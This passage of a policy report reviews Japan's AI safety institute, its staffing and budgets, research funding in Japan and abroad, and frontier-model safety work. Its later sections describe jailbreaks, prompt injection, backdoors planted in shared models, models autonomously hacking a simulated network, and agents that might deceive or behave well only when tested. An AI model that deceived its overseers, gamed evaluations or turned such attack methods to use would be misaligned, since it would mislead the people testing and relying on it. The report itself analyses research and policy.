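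Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety as a state, "based on a human-centric approach", that combines safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The aim is to reduce "societal risks", which may be physical, psychological or economic. This definition is close to the Social Principles of 2019 and does not mention alignment or loss of human control, although "physical risks", read generously, could include the consequences of both.

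J-AISI mainly produces guides for companies. One sets out ten aspects of safety that a company should evaluate. Another explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. J-AISI revised both in March 2025, adding material on multimodal systems to the evaluation guide and detailed procedures from a trial on a prototype to the red-teaming guide.

Companies needed expertise and much trial and error to turn the guides into actual tests, so in September 2025 J-AISI released an open-source evaluation tool with its own test data. Murakami's *AISIの活動紹介* (2026) explains that the tool reuses existing open-source software to run automatic tests and adds checks based on the guides. Some of these checks are questions for the company, such as whether it tracks where its data came from or has published a system card, a document about a system's abilities and risks. The automatic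 tests matter more, because a company can answer yes to both questions and still have a dangerous model.

J-AISI belongs to an international network of ten institutes that test models together. The network's second joint exercise compared ways of evaluating language models in different languages, which matters to Japan because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply in Japanese. The institutes published reports on the second and third exercises in mid-2025. The Cabinet Office credits Japan with leading the network's joint testing. In October 2026, J-AISI held its first technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart. 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site, reports that 30 people attended and that the Korean side presented its red teaming of multimodal models.

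In October 2025 J-AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. According to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), the two will exchange information on how companies can evaluate the abilities, limits and risks of their models. The Cabinet Office adds that they will cooperate on tools and benchmarks. Neither description includes a commitment to give J-AISI access to unreleased models, although the Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to eventually evaluate new products from companies that have signed such memoranda.

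### The Cabinet Office's criticism

The Cabinet Office's draft, dated 7 April 2026, concludes that J-AISI has been unable to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself because it lacks the staff and facilities for technical research. J-AISI had only recently started paying companies to do such work. NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks whether an AI produces harmful output, and J-AISI released it in its own name. J-AISI also gave other countries, in its own name, datasets that NII had made to improve the safety of Japanese language models. The draft does not name these datasets, but the description fits AnswerCarefully.

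According to the draft, J-AISI had also not examined models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's opinions. In practice it had produced only guides for companies.

The Cabinet Office's other complaint is that J-AISI uses its partners' research but does not direct it. A body of 30 people would waste time repeating NII's work, but relying on partners means that J-AISI gets answers mainly to questions the researchers already wanted to study. For example, NII had good reasons to study harmful answers in Japanese, but it may have no particular reason to look for backdoors in foreign models.

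It is less clear that J-AISI should give its partners orders. In comments that the Cabinet Office collected in March 2026, respondents stressed the need to keep the institutes' research diverse while strengthening the whole system around J-AISI. They also asked for regular meetings at which the partners can speak frankly. A government that wants both independent research and quick answers to security questions may need to fund them separately.

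J-AISI's own report, published a week before the draft, explains the problem differently. J-AISI agrees that it is short of people, and blames a general shortage of AI specialists and the limits on civil servants' pay. But it also calls itself a "virtual organization" whose staff work under several layers of management and the differing information rules of many bodies, which makes it hard to react quickly. It also defends the broad scope of its work, arguing that users find it easier to understand safety work that covers the use of AI than work that only goes deeper into the technology.

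The two explanations have different remedies. More money would help J-AISI buy computers and hire researchers, but would not simplify its management. The Cabinet Office's plan to borrow 13 officials from ministries for one or two years could complicate it further. Five of the 13 would work on guidelines, data quality and certification, and only three on AI security and national security. J-AISI needs researchers and engineers to run its own tests, and is hiring them separately.

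### Staff and money

Official figures all show that J-AISI is much smaller than the British institute, but they disagree about the American one:

| | Japan | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, according to the Cabinet Office | 31, including people with other posts | 200 or more, 90 of them experts | About 30, as of 2024 |
| Staff, according to Japan AISI | About 30 | About 200 | About 60 |
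| Planned staff | 60, then 100 | 300 | 80 |
| Budget figure in the Cabinet Office draft | 380 million yen (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget) | £100 million at the start | $10 million (2024) |

The American figures may differ because the Cabinet Office used an older one. The budgets are not strictly comparable, since the British figure is a founding sum and the Japanese figure is a supplement for a single year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives a better comparison. The American centre still receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British centre's budget, which is therefore roughly $80 million. The American centre, recently renamed CAISSI, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

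Japan's supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provides 8.8 billion yen to strengthen J-AISI, 23 times the earlier supplement. At the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's draft, that is about $59 million, nearly six times the American centre's yearly budget. But it is a one-off sum, and J-AISI will not spend all of it on its own staff and computers. Part of it pays AIST to study the safety of robots that work alongside people. The economy ministry's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) shows money for the work on agents and benchmarks passing through IPA to private contractors.

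Recruitment is a harder problem. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for a staff of 200, to match Britain. The Cabinet Office's roadmap provides for 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, so J-AISI would have half of Takaichi's target in March 2029. Under the roadmap, J-AISI would also build test facilities before evaluating models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models may change a great deal in the meantime.

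### Two basic plans in seven months

The legal basis for this expansion is the AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force in September 2025. The act relies mainly on voluntary cooperation by companies and requires the government to adopt a basic plan for AI. The cabinet approved the first plan on 23 December 2025. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reports that the draft plan called for J-AISI's staff to double "immediately" from about 30.

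The government revised the plan after only six months, in July, with the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) explains that the drafters had in mind the growing danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

Its section on "Leading AI Governance" gives J-AISI a larger role in national security. J-AISI is to evaluate highly capable frontier models "proactively", assess their hacking abilities, and collect reports of vulnerabilities and incidents from abroad. The plan also calls for a way to feed J-AISI's findings into regulations, guidelines and the work of ministries. This matters because a warning about a model achieves little if no ministry has to consider it. The section promises more technical staff but sets no number.

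J-AISI's organisation has changed in the same direction. In March 2026 its secretariat had six teams, including one for standards and one for promoting the use of AI. The July overview shows three groups, including one that researches evaluation and one that verifies safety. In May, Murakami still cited the March figure of 30 staff and a planned expansion to about 60. No later official count appears to be public as of early December 2026, so it is unclear how far the expansion has progressed.

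### Which research reaches J-AISI

The clearest route from research to J-AISI is a project Sekine helped start in October 2025 to build shared safety benchmarks for generative AI. NII's safety group paid for the first year, and J-AISI was to take over from April 2026. The plan covers eight areas, including jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), agents and robotics. By the end of October 2025, 74 people had joined as volunteers. Murakami describes the benchmarks as the foundation for J-AISI's future test facilities. The economy ministry wants three datasets and one evaluation program from the work, as well as a scheme for certifying AI systems.

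This project would give J-AISI more control over what researchers study and fix one weakness of the AnswerCarefully dataset. NII published the dataset's test questions, so a developer can train a model on them and get a misleadingly high score. The new project will publish training data but keep the test questions secret inside an evaluation platform. However, it explicitly takes the developers' point of view and welcomes volunteers from companies. If the people who write the secret questions also build the models, J-AISI will need rules to separate the two jobs.

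Nothing comparable appears to connect J-AISI with the Trusted Quality AI area. Neither J-AISI's status report nor the Cabinet Office's draft mentions CREST, and no public document appears to show J-AISI using a result from any of the twelve teams. There are many personal and institutional ties. Murakami, for example, sits on NII's steering committee, according to Murakami's *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて* (2025). AI Standards Hub's *Kit Kitamura* describes a J-AISI expert who is also a visiting researcher at AIST. Such ties make it easier for results to reach J-AISI, but they are not evidence that any have.

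J-AISI could start with fake media, testing how well the fake-video detector from Isao Echizen's team works on the output of current models. The Second Basic Plan already supports technology for recognising AI-generated content, partly to improve Japan's ability to evaluate AI.

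## How the programme compares with funding abroad and with frontier-model research

Between 2021 and 2025, France, the United States and the United Kingdom opened public programmes with aims similar to those of the Trusted Quality AI area. Some are no larger than the Japanese one. The programmes differ mainly in what counts as evidence that an AI system is safe, and research on frontier models uses yet another kind of evidence.

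### Four programmes abroad

The table uses exchange rates of 150 yen to the dollar and 200 yen to the pound, which come from the Cabinet Office's plan for J-AISI, and an assumed rate of 175 yen to the euro.

| Programme | Money | Billion yen | Dates | Selection | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Quality AI area, Japan | 3.7 billion yen | 3.7 | 2020–2028 | 12 of 128 applications | Trust in AI, from fake media to causal inference |
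| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, US | $20 million | 3.0 | Calls in 2023 and 2024, projects of up to four years | Open to US universities and non-profits, about nine awards per call planned | Safety of systems that contain machine learning |
| Confiance.ai, France | €45 million | 7.9 | 2021–2024 | 13 founding companies and institutes, others joined through calls | Tools for building AI into critical products |
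| Alignment Project, UK and Canada | About £15 million | 3.0 | From July 2025 | Open call to researchers in several countries | Keeping AI under control and in line with human values |
| Safeguarded AI, UK | £59 million | 11.8 | From 2024 | Open calls run by a programme director | Mathematical safety guarantees |

The American programme, run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), has the clearest definition of success. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) requires developers to explain informally why a system is safe in unpredictable surroundings and to support the explanation with rigorous evidence that the system meets a precise specification. Applicants had to state the assumptions under which their safety claims would hold, and NSF returned unread any proposal that lacked a safety plan. JST's evaluators asked the Japanese teams for something similar in 2025, when the first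 projects had about a year left.

NSF also excluded two popular kinds of research: work that makes a system safer only by making it more accurate, and work on defending systems against attackers. The second exclusion ruled out most research on jailbreaks.

In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to eleven projects, or about $1 million each. Trusted Quality AI teams get about $2.1 million each on average, but over five and a half years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with risks from advanced AI, contributed $5 million, a quarter of the American programme's planned budget, but only two of the eleven projects are mainly about generative AI. Most of the others deal with robots, self-driving cars, power grids or systems that learn by trial and error. On this evidence, the American programme was not much closer to frontier-model research than the Japanese one.

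Confiance.ai resembles AIST's quality guideline more than it resembles CREST. According to ActuIA, a French trade publication, its founders included Airbus, Renault and Thales, which wanted a platform of software tools for products whose failure could seriously hurt people or damage property. The programme ended in September 2024. CEA-List, a research institute that took part, counts 120 published documents and more than 60 software components, 30 of which the programme developed itself. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* presents the work as vital for applying the EU's AI Act in industry. An association now maintains and spreads the results, according to IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI*. The programme succeeds if companies use its tools, but the number of components does not show whether they do or whether their products have become safer.

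Safeguarded AI has the largest budget and the most ambitious standard of proof. It belongs to ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, and its first programme director, David Dalrymple, designed it around a "gatekeeper" that checks what an AI system proposes to do. The gatekeeper needs a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a precise statement of what must not happen, and a proof that the proposed action keeps the risk below a chosen limit. For example, an AI that balances an electricity grid could carry out a plan only if the gatekeeper had proved that a blackout was sufficiently unlikely. The proof covers only the model of the grid, so an event missing from the model could still cause a blackout. Takeuchi's statistical tests have the same limitation on a smaller scale, because their guarantee depends on assumptions about noise.

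The Alignment Project is the only one of the five devoted entirely to alignment. The Cabinet Office describes it as a fund for research on managing and controlling fast-developing AI so that it acts in line with human values and ethics. Researchers have no agreed test for whether AI does this, so each funded project also has to work out what would count as evidence of progress.

### Looking for partners in France and America

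JST wanted the Trusted Quality AI area to raise the international profile of Japanese research, so in 2021 and 2022 it opened the area to joint proposals with French researchers. France's national research agency, ANR, would have funded the French side. JST received eight joint proposals but funded none of them.

This result is weak evidence of the quality of the proposals. The area funded seven of the 87 applications in those two rounds, or 8%. At that rate, any group of eight applications has about an even chance of receiving no funding.

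Few teams submitted joint proposals, and the 2022 rules gave Japanese team leaders little reason to do so. JST let a leader submit either a joint proposal or an ordinary one, but not both, and gave joint proposals no advantage. Joint teams also had to write in English, apply to ANR four weeks before the Japanese deadline, and convince both agencies.

The area began looking for an American partner in June 2023, when it approached NSF. Two of its researchers went to an event for NSF's AI institutes at Carnegie Mellon University in 2024. JST then concluded that a suitable partner at NSF would be hard to find. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was still taking applications until January 2024, but only from US institutions. By early 2025, JST had heard that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, was considering cooperation on AI, but nothing had been agreed.

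The area had looser contacts abroad, which spread ideas but brought no joint funding. Its researchers joined yearly workshops with ERCIM, a European network of computing institutes, and a 2022 meeting near Paris where one of three panels was about AI and trust. Ito's team founded a competition in collective decision-making that attracted 17 teams from around the world, and JST reports that researchers at Google DeepMind and Harvard have cited the team's work.

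JST and ANR held another joint call in 2026, but for different CREST areas. One was a newer area on humans and AI living and working together, and the other was on the mathematics of prediction and control (ANR, 2026). The call closed on 2 June. French teams could get up to €500,000 over five years, while the Japanese limit was 300 million yen over five and a half years, more than three times as much, according to ANR's answers to applicants. ANR evaluates each proposal before JST does, and both must agree to fund it. JST's *FY2026 Call for Proposals Now Open* (2026) gave late September as the date for results, but no joint award appears to be public as of early December 2026.

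A call with Britain was far more popular. JST's *先端国際共同研究推進事業（ASPIRE）日本－英国共同研究「AI・情報分野」2025年度新規課題の決定について* (2026) reports 85 applications and four awards. This suggests that Japanese researchers can find foreign partners when a scheme exists for that purpose, but the call covered AI and data science in general, so the 85 groups did not necessarily all want to work on trusted AI.

### What frontier-model research does differently

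The Trusted Quality AI teams mostly worry that AI will mislead people or serve them badly. For example, a doctor may accept an AI's wrong reading, or a voter may believe a fake video. Frontier-model researchers share some of these worries, but they also worry about what a capable model might do by itself or help an attacker do.

For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network on every completed run without human help. The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, so the comparison still shows a large increase in ability. No Trusted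 Quality AI team measures such abilities.

A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, which a university could easily afford. Getting a model with its safeguards switched off and building a realistic network to attack would be much harder. According to the Cabinet Office, the British institute has privileged access to leading models and priority access to computing power.

Researchers need still more access to change a model or look inside it. Inui's team can study a language model's internal workings only if it can obtain the model's parameters, which developers of the leading models rarely publish. Funding is also a limit, since the average Trusted Quality AI team has about $380,000 a year to cover both researchers and computers.

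Anthropic can retrain its own models, and did so for *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Kutasov and colleagues studied which kinds of training stop a model from misbehaving in new situations. In one experiment, they trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the score, but did not improve results in separate audits.

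The last finding matters for judging success in both fields, because a model can learn to pass a test without becoming safer elsewhere. Researchers therefore need a second test that does not resemble the training. But most Trusted Quality AI teams first have to agree on what to measure. Aizawa proposes measuring people's trust, but trust is a good result only when the system deserves it.

The two kinds of research also work at different speeds. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's team would move away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months. Aizawa thinks Japan does not lead the world in AI and should first train capable researchers without demanding quick results. This approach is reasonable for basic theory such as Sugiyama's, but riskier for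 projects on particular systems, which may be obsolete before a project of five and a half years ends.

### Overlaps and gaps

The strongest overlap is between the Inui team's study of language models' internal workings and Anthropic's interpretability research. Both groups need to know whether a model's statements about itself can be trusted. Anthropic's researchers have made progress on translating a model's internal activity into text, and the company already uses such tools to help monitor its own models. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

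Research on fake media, such as that of Echizen's team, overlaps with frontier-model safety because better models can produce more convincing fakes. But detecting fakes may not be enough. In a series of online experiments on fact-checking, Inui's team found that more people than expected avoided articles that refuted false claims they already believed. The order and manner of presentation could make people more willing to correct their beliefs. This kind of research would help AI companies that label fakes or attach warnings to answers.

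Yamada's work on over-reliance is just as relevant to general-purpose models. Someone who lets an AI agent write software has to decide when to check its work, much as a radiologist does with an AI that reads X-rays. But the agent's tasks vary far more, so its past record is a poorer guide to how well it will do the next one.

According to the list of projects, none of the twelve teams studies whether a model might deceive its developers or users. Takamaeda's team comes closest, with research on delayed backdoor attacks in federated learning, a method in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. In a backdoor attack, one participant plants a hidden behaviour in the shared model. This is relevant to deception because the model can look normal until something triggers the behaviour. But the attacker adds this behaviour deliberately, whereas alignment researchers also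 worry that a model could learn to deceive without anyone intending it.

No team in the programme tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking or helping to make weapons, and none works on keeping control of a capable system that resists correction. Goto's recommender gives users more control over AI in an everyday sense, but it has no goals of its own that would make it resist correction.

The American list has some of the same gaps, as none of the eleven summaries mentions deception or tests of dangerous capabilities. But two of the projects are closer to the problem of control than anything in the Japanese list. Researchers at Harvard are seeking mathematical assurance that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour, and a Princeton team is building a supervisor that intervenes when a robot is about to do something unsafe.

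### Whether the gaps matter

In JST's submission, Aizawa defends the area's emphasis on people, arguing that questions about fairness, prejudice and ethics existed long before AI and that a new technology will not suddenly settle them. Likewise, nobody can make AI explainable without knowing how people understand things and where their understanding fails.

Suppose an X-ray assistant makes five errors in every 100 images, and an attentive radiologist catches four of them. If the radiologist begins to trust the assistant too much and catches only one, the number of errors that reach patients rises from one to four. The assistant has not changed, so research on its goals would not explain the harm. Hospitals already face this problem with ordinary classifiers.

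Other researchers doubt that methods for such systems will be enough for more capable ones. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that more capable systems can better exploit weaknesses in oversight and testing, and may fail in ways that have so far appeared only in theory or in the laboratory. An X-ray classifier's test results are a fair guide to its behaviour on similar images because it does not distinguish tests from ordinary use, but an agent that can recognise a test may behave well only during testing.

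If an agent behaves better when watched, Yamada's trust-calibration system will overestimate the agent's reliability and encourage people to trust it too much. The method could still be useful for agents, but only after alignment researchers have made the estimate believable.

Methods used in frontier-model research can also fail to carry over to new settings. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The argument against narrow methods is therefore a good reason to retest every method on the systems people use, but it does not show that existing alignment methods work.

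### JST's newer projects

JST has since moved closer to frontier-model safety. Its K Program, which develops technology important to economic security, funds a project that attacks language models to find their weaknesses. Institute of Science Tokyo's *Red Teaming Framework for Misalignment of Large Language Models* gives the project's dates as fiscal 2024 to 2029. The project's leader, Jun Sakuma, is also a co-investigator in Takeuchi's Trusted Quality AI team and leads a team at RIKEN AIP.

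The project is for organisations that use models from elsewhere and cannot easily assess their risks. Institute of Science Tokyo's *Red Teaming Framework (RTF)* describes a framework that lets an evaluator choose a model and the test conditions. The framework sends the model both ordinary test questions and attacks, evaluates the answers, and displays the results by type of risk. A company could check whether a model that refuses to explain a crime will do so when the request is part of a story. The framework works on models run on the evaluator's own computers and on models available only over the internet.

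Sakuma's team writes the ordinary questions by hand in Japanese, with sample answers and notes on what is wrong with the bad answers. Programs generate new attacks for each evaluation, so a developer cannot just train a model to refuse a fixed list. The attacks include jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The team also plans to study what causes misalignment and how to suppress it. It is setting up computers that can train and evaluate state-of-the-art language models, which would ease one of the shortages that limit the Trusted Quality AI teams.

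The project uses "misalignment" in a broader and shallower sense than most alignment researchers do. Institute of Science Tokyo's *Data Foundation* lists six types: misinformation, harmful information, discrimination, disobeying instructions, breaking licences and leaking personal data. An evaluator can look for all six in a single answer, so a model that behaves well under evaluation and badly afterwards could pass. The team intends to add more types, which may include deception. It does not disclose the number of questions or the attacks it uses, because developers could exploit that information. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how thorough the tests are, and the team does not appear to have published results for any named model.

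The newer CREST area in the French call began in 2025 under Kiyoshi Izumi of the University of Tokyo. JST's *Creation of Interdisciplinary System Foundation for a Symbiotic and Collaborative Society* (2025) lists "loss of human control" among the concerns behind the new area, but the 2022 call for the Trusted Quality AI area did not. JST invited research on rules of conduct that would stop AI from threatening people, on managing large groups of AI systems, and on preventing people from losing their independence of thought. JST's *Fundamental Research & Development for a Symbiotic and Collaborative Society* (2025) describes a sister PRESTO area under Naomi Yamashita of Kyoto University.

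JST's *Symbiotic AI Interdisciplinary System* lists the six teams chosen in 2025:

| Leader | Institution | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Tetsunari Inamura | Tamagawa University | Digital "twins" that help people change their habits or recover from illness |
| Kazutoshi Sasahara | Institute of Science Tokyo | AI that builds trust and strengthens resistance to fake news |
| Kazunori Terada | Gifu University | AI that infers people's thoughts and feelings to help them resolve conflicts of interest |
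| Itsuki Noda | Hokkaido University | Simulations for planning transport, disaster prevention and towns |
| Daisuke Bekki | Ochanomizu University | Checking language models' reasoning with formal linguistics |
| Taro Maeda | University of Osaka | Communication between people and AI through body language |

There is some continuity with the older area. Sasahara was a co-investigator in Echizen's team, and Echizen is now a collaborator in Sasahara's.

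Bekki's project is the most relevant to frontier models. It runs from October 2025 to March 2031 and addresses the difficulty of showing that a language model's reasoning is valid. In *The Nexus of Human-LLM Interaction*, Bekki proposes checking that reasoning with a "linguistic pipeline", a program that turns sentences into logical formulas and tries to prove one from the others. Suppose a contract states that every tenant must give notice and that Sato is a tenant. If a language model concludes that Sato need not give notice, the pipeline can prove the opposite and show each step. Bekki's team also wants to reward language models during training for reasoning that passes the check.

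This could work well for contracts and patents, where much depends on exact wording. It will be harder where the premises are uncertain or the conclusion rests on common sense. The check also covers only the reasoning the model writes down. A proof can be valid even if the model reached its answer another way, a problem Inui's team is studying.

None of the six teams focuses mainly on loss of control, although JST raised the concern in its call. Terada's team comes closest, since it wants AI to influence people's behaviour without reducing their autonomy, but its cases are customer support and medical decisions. The teams chosen in 2026 could focus on loss of control. For now, the newer area mostly continues research on how people and AI can work together, and JST's most direct work on the safety of language models is in the K Program.
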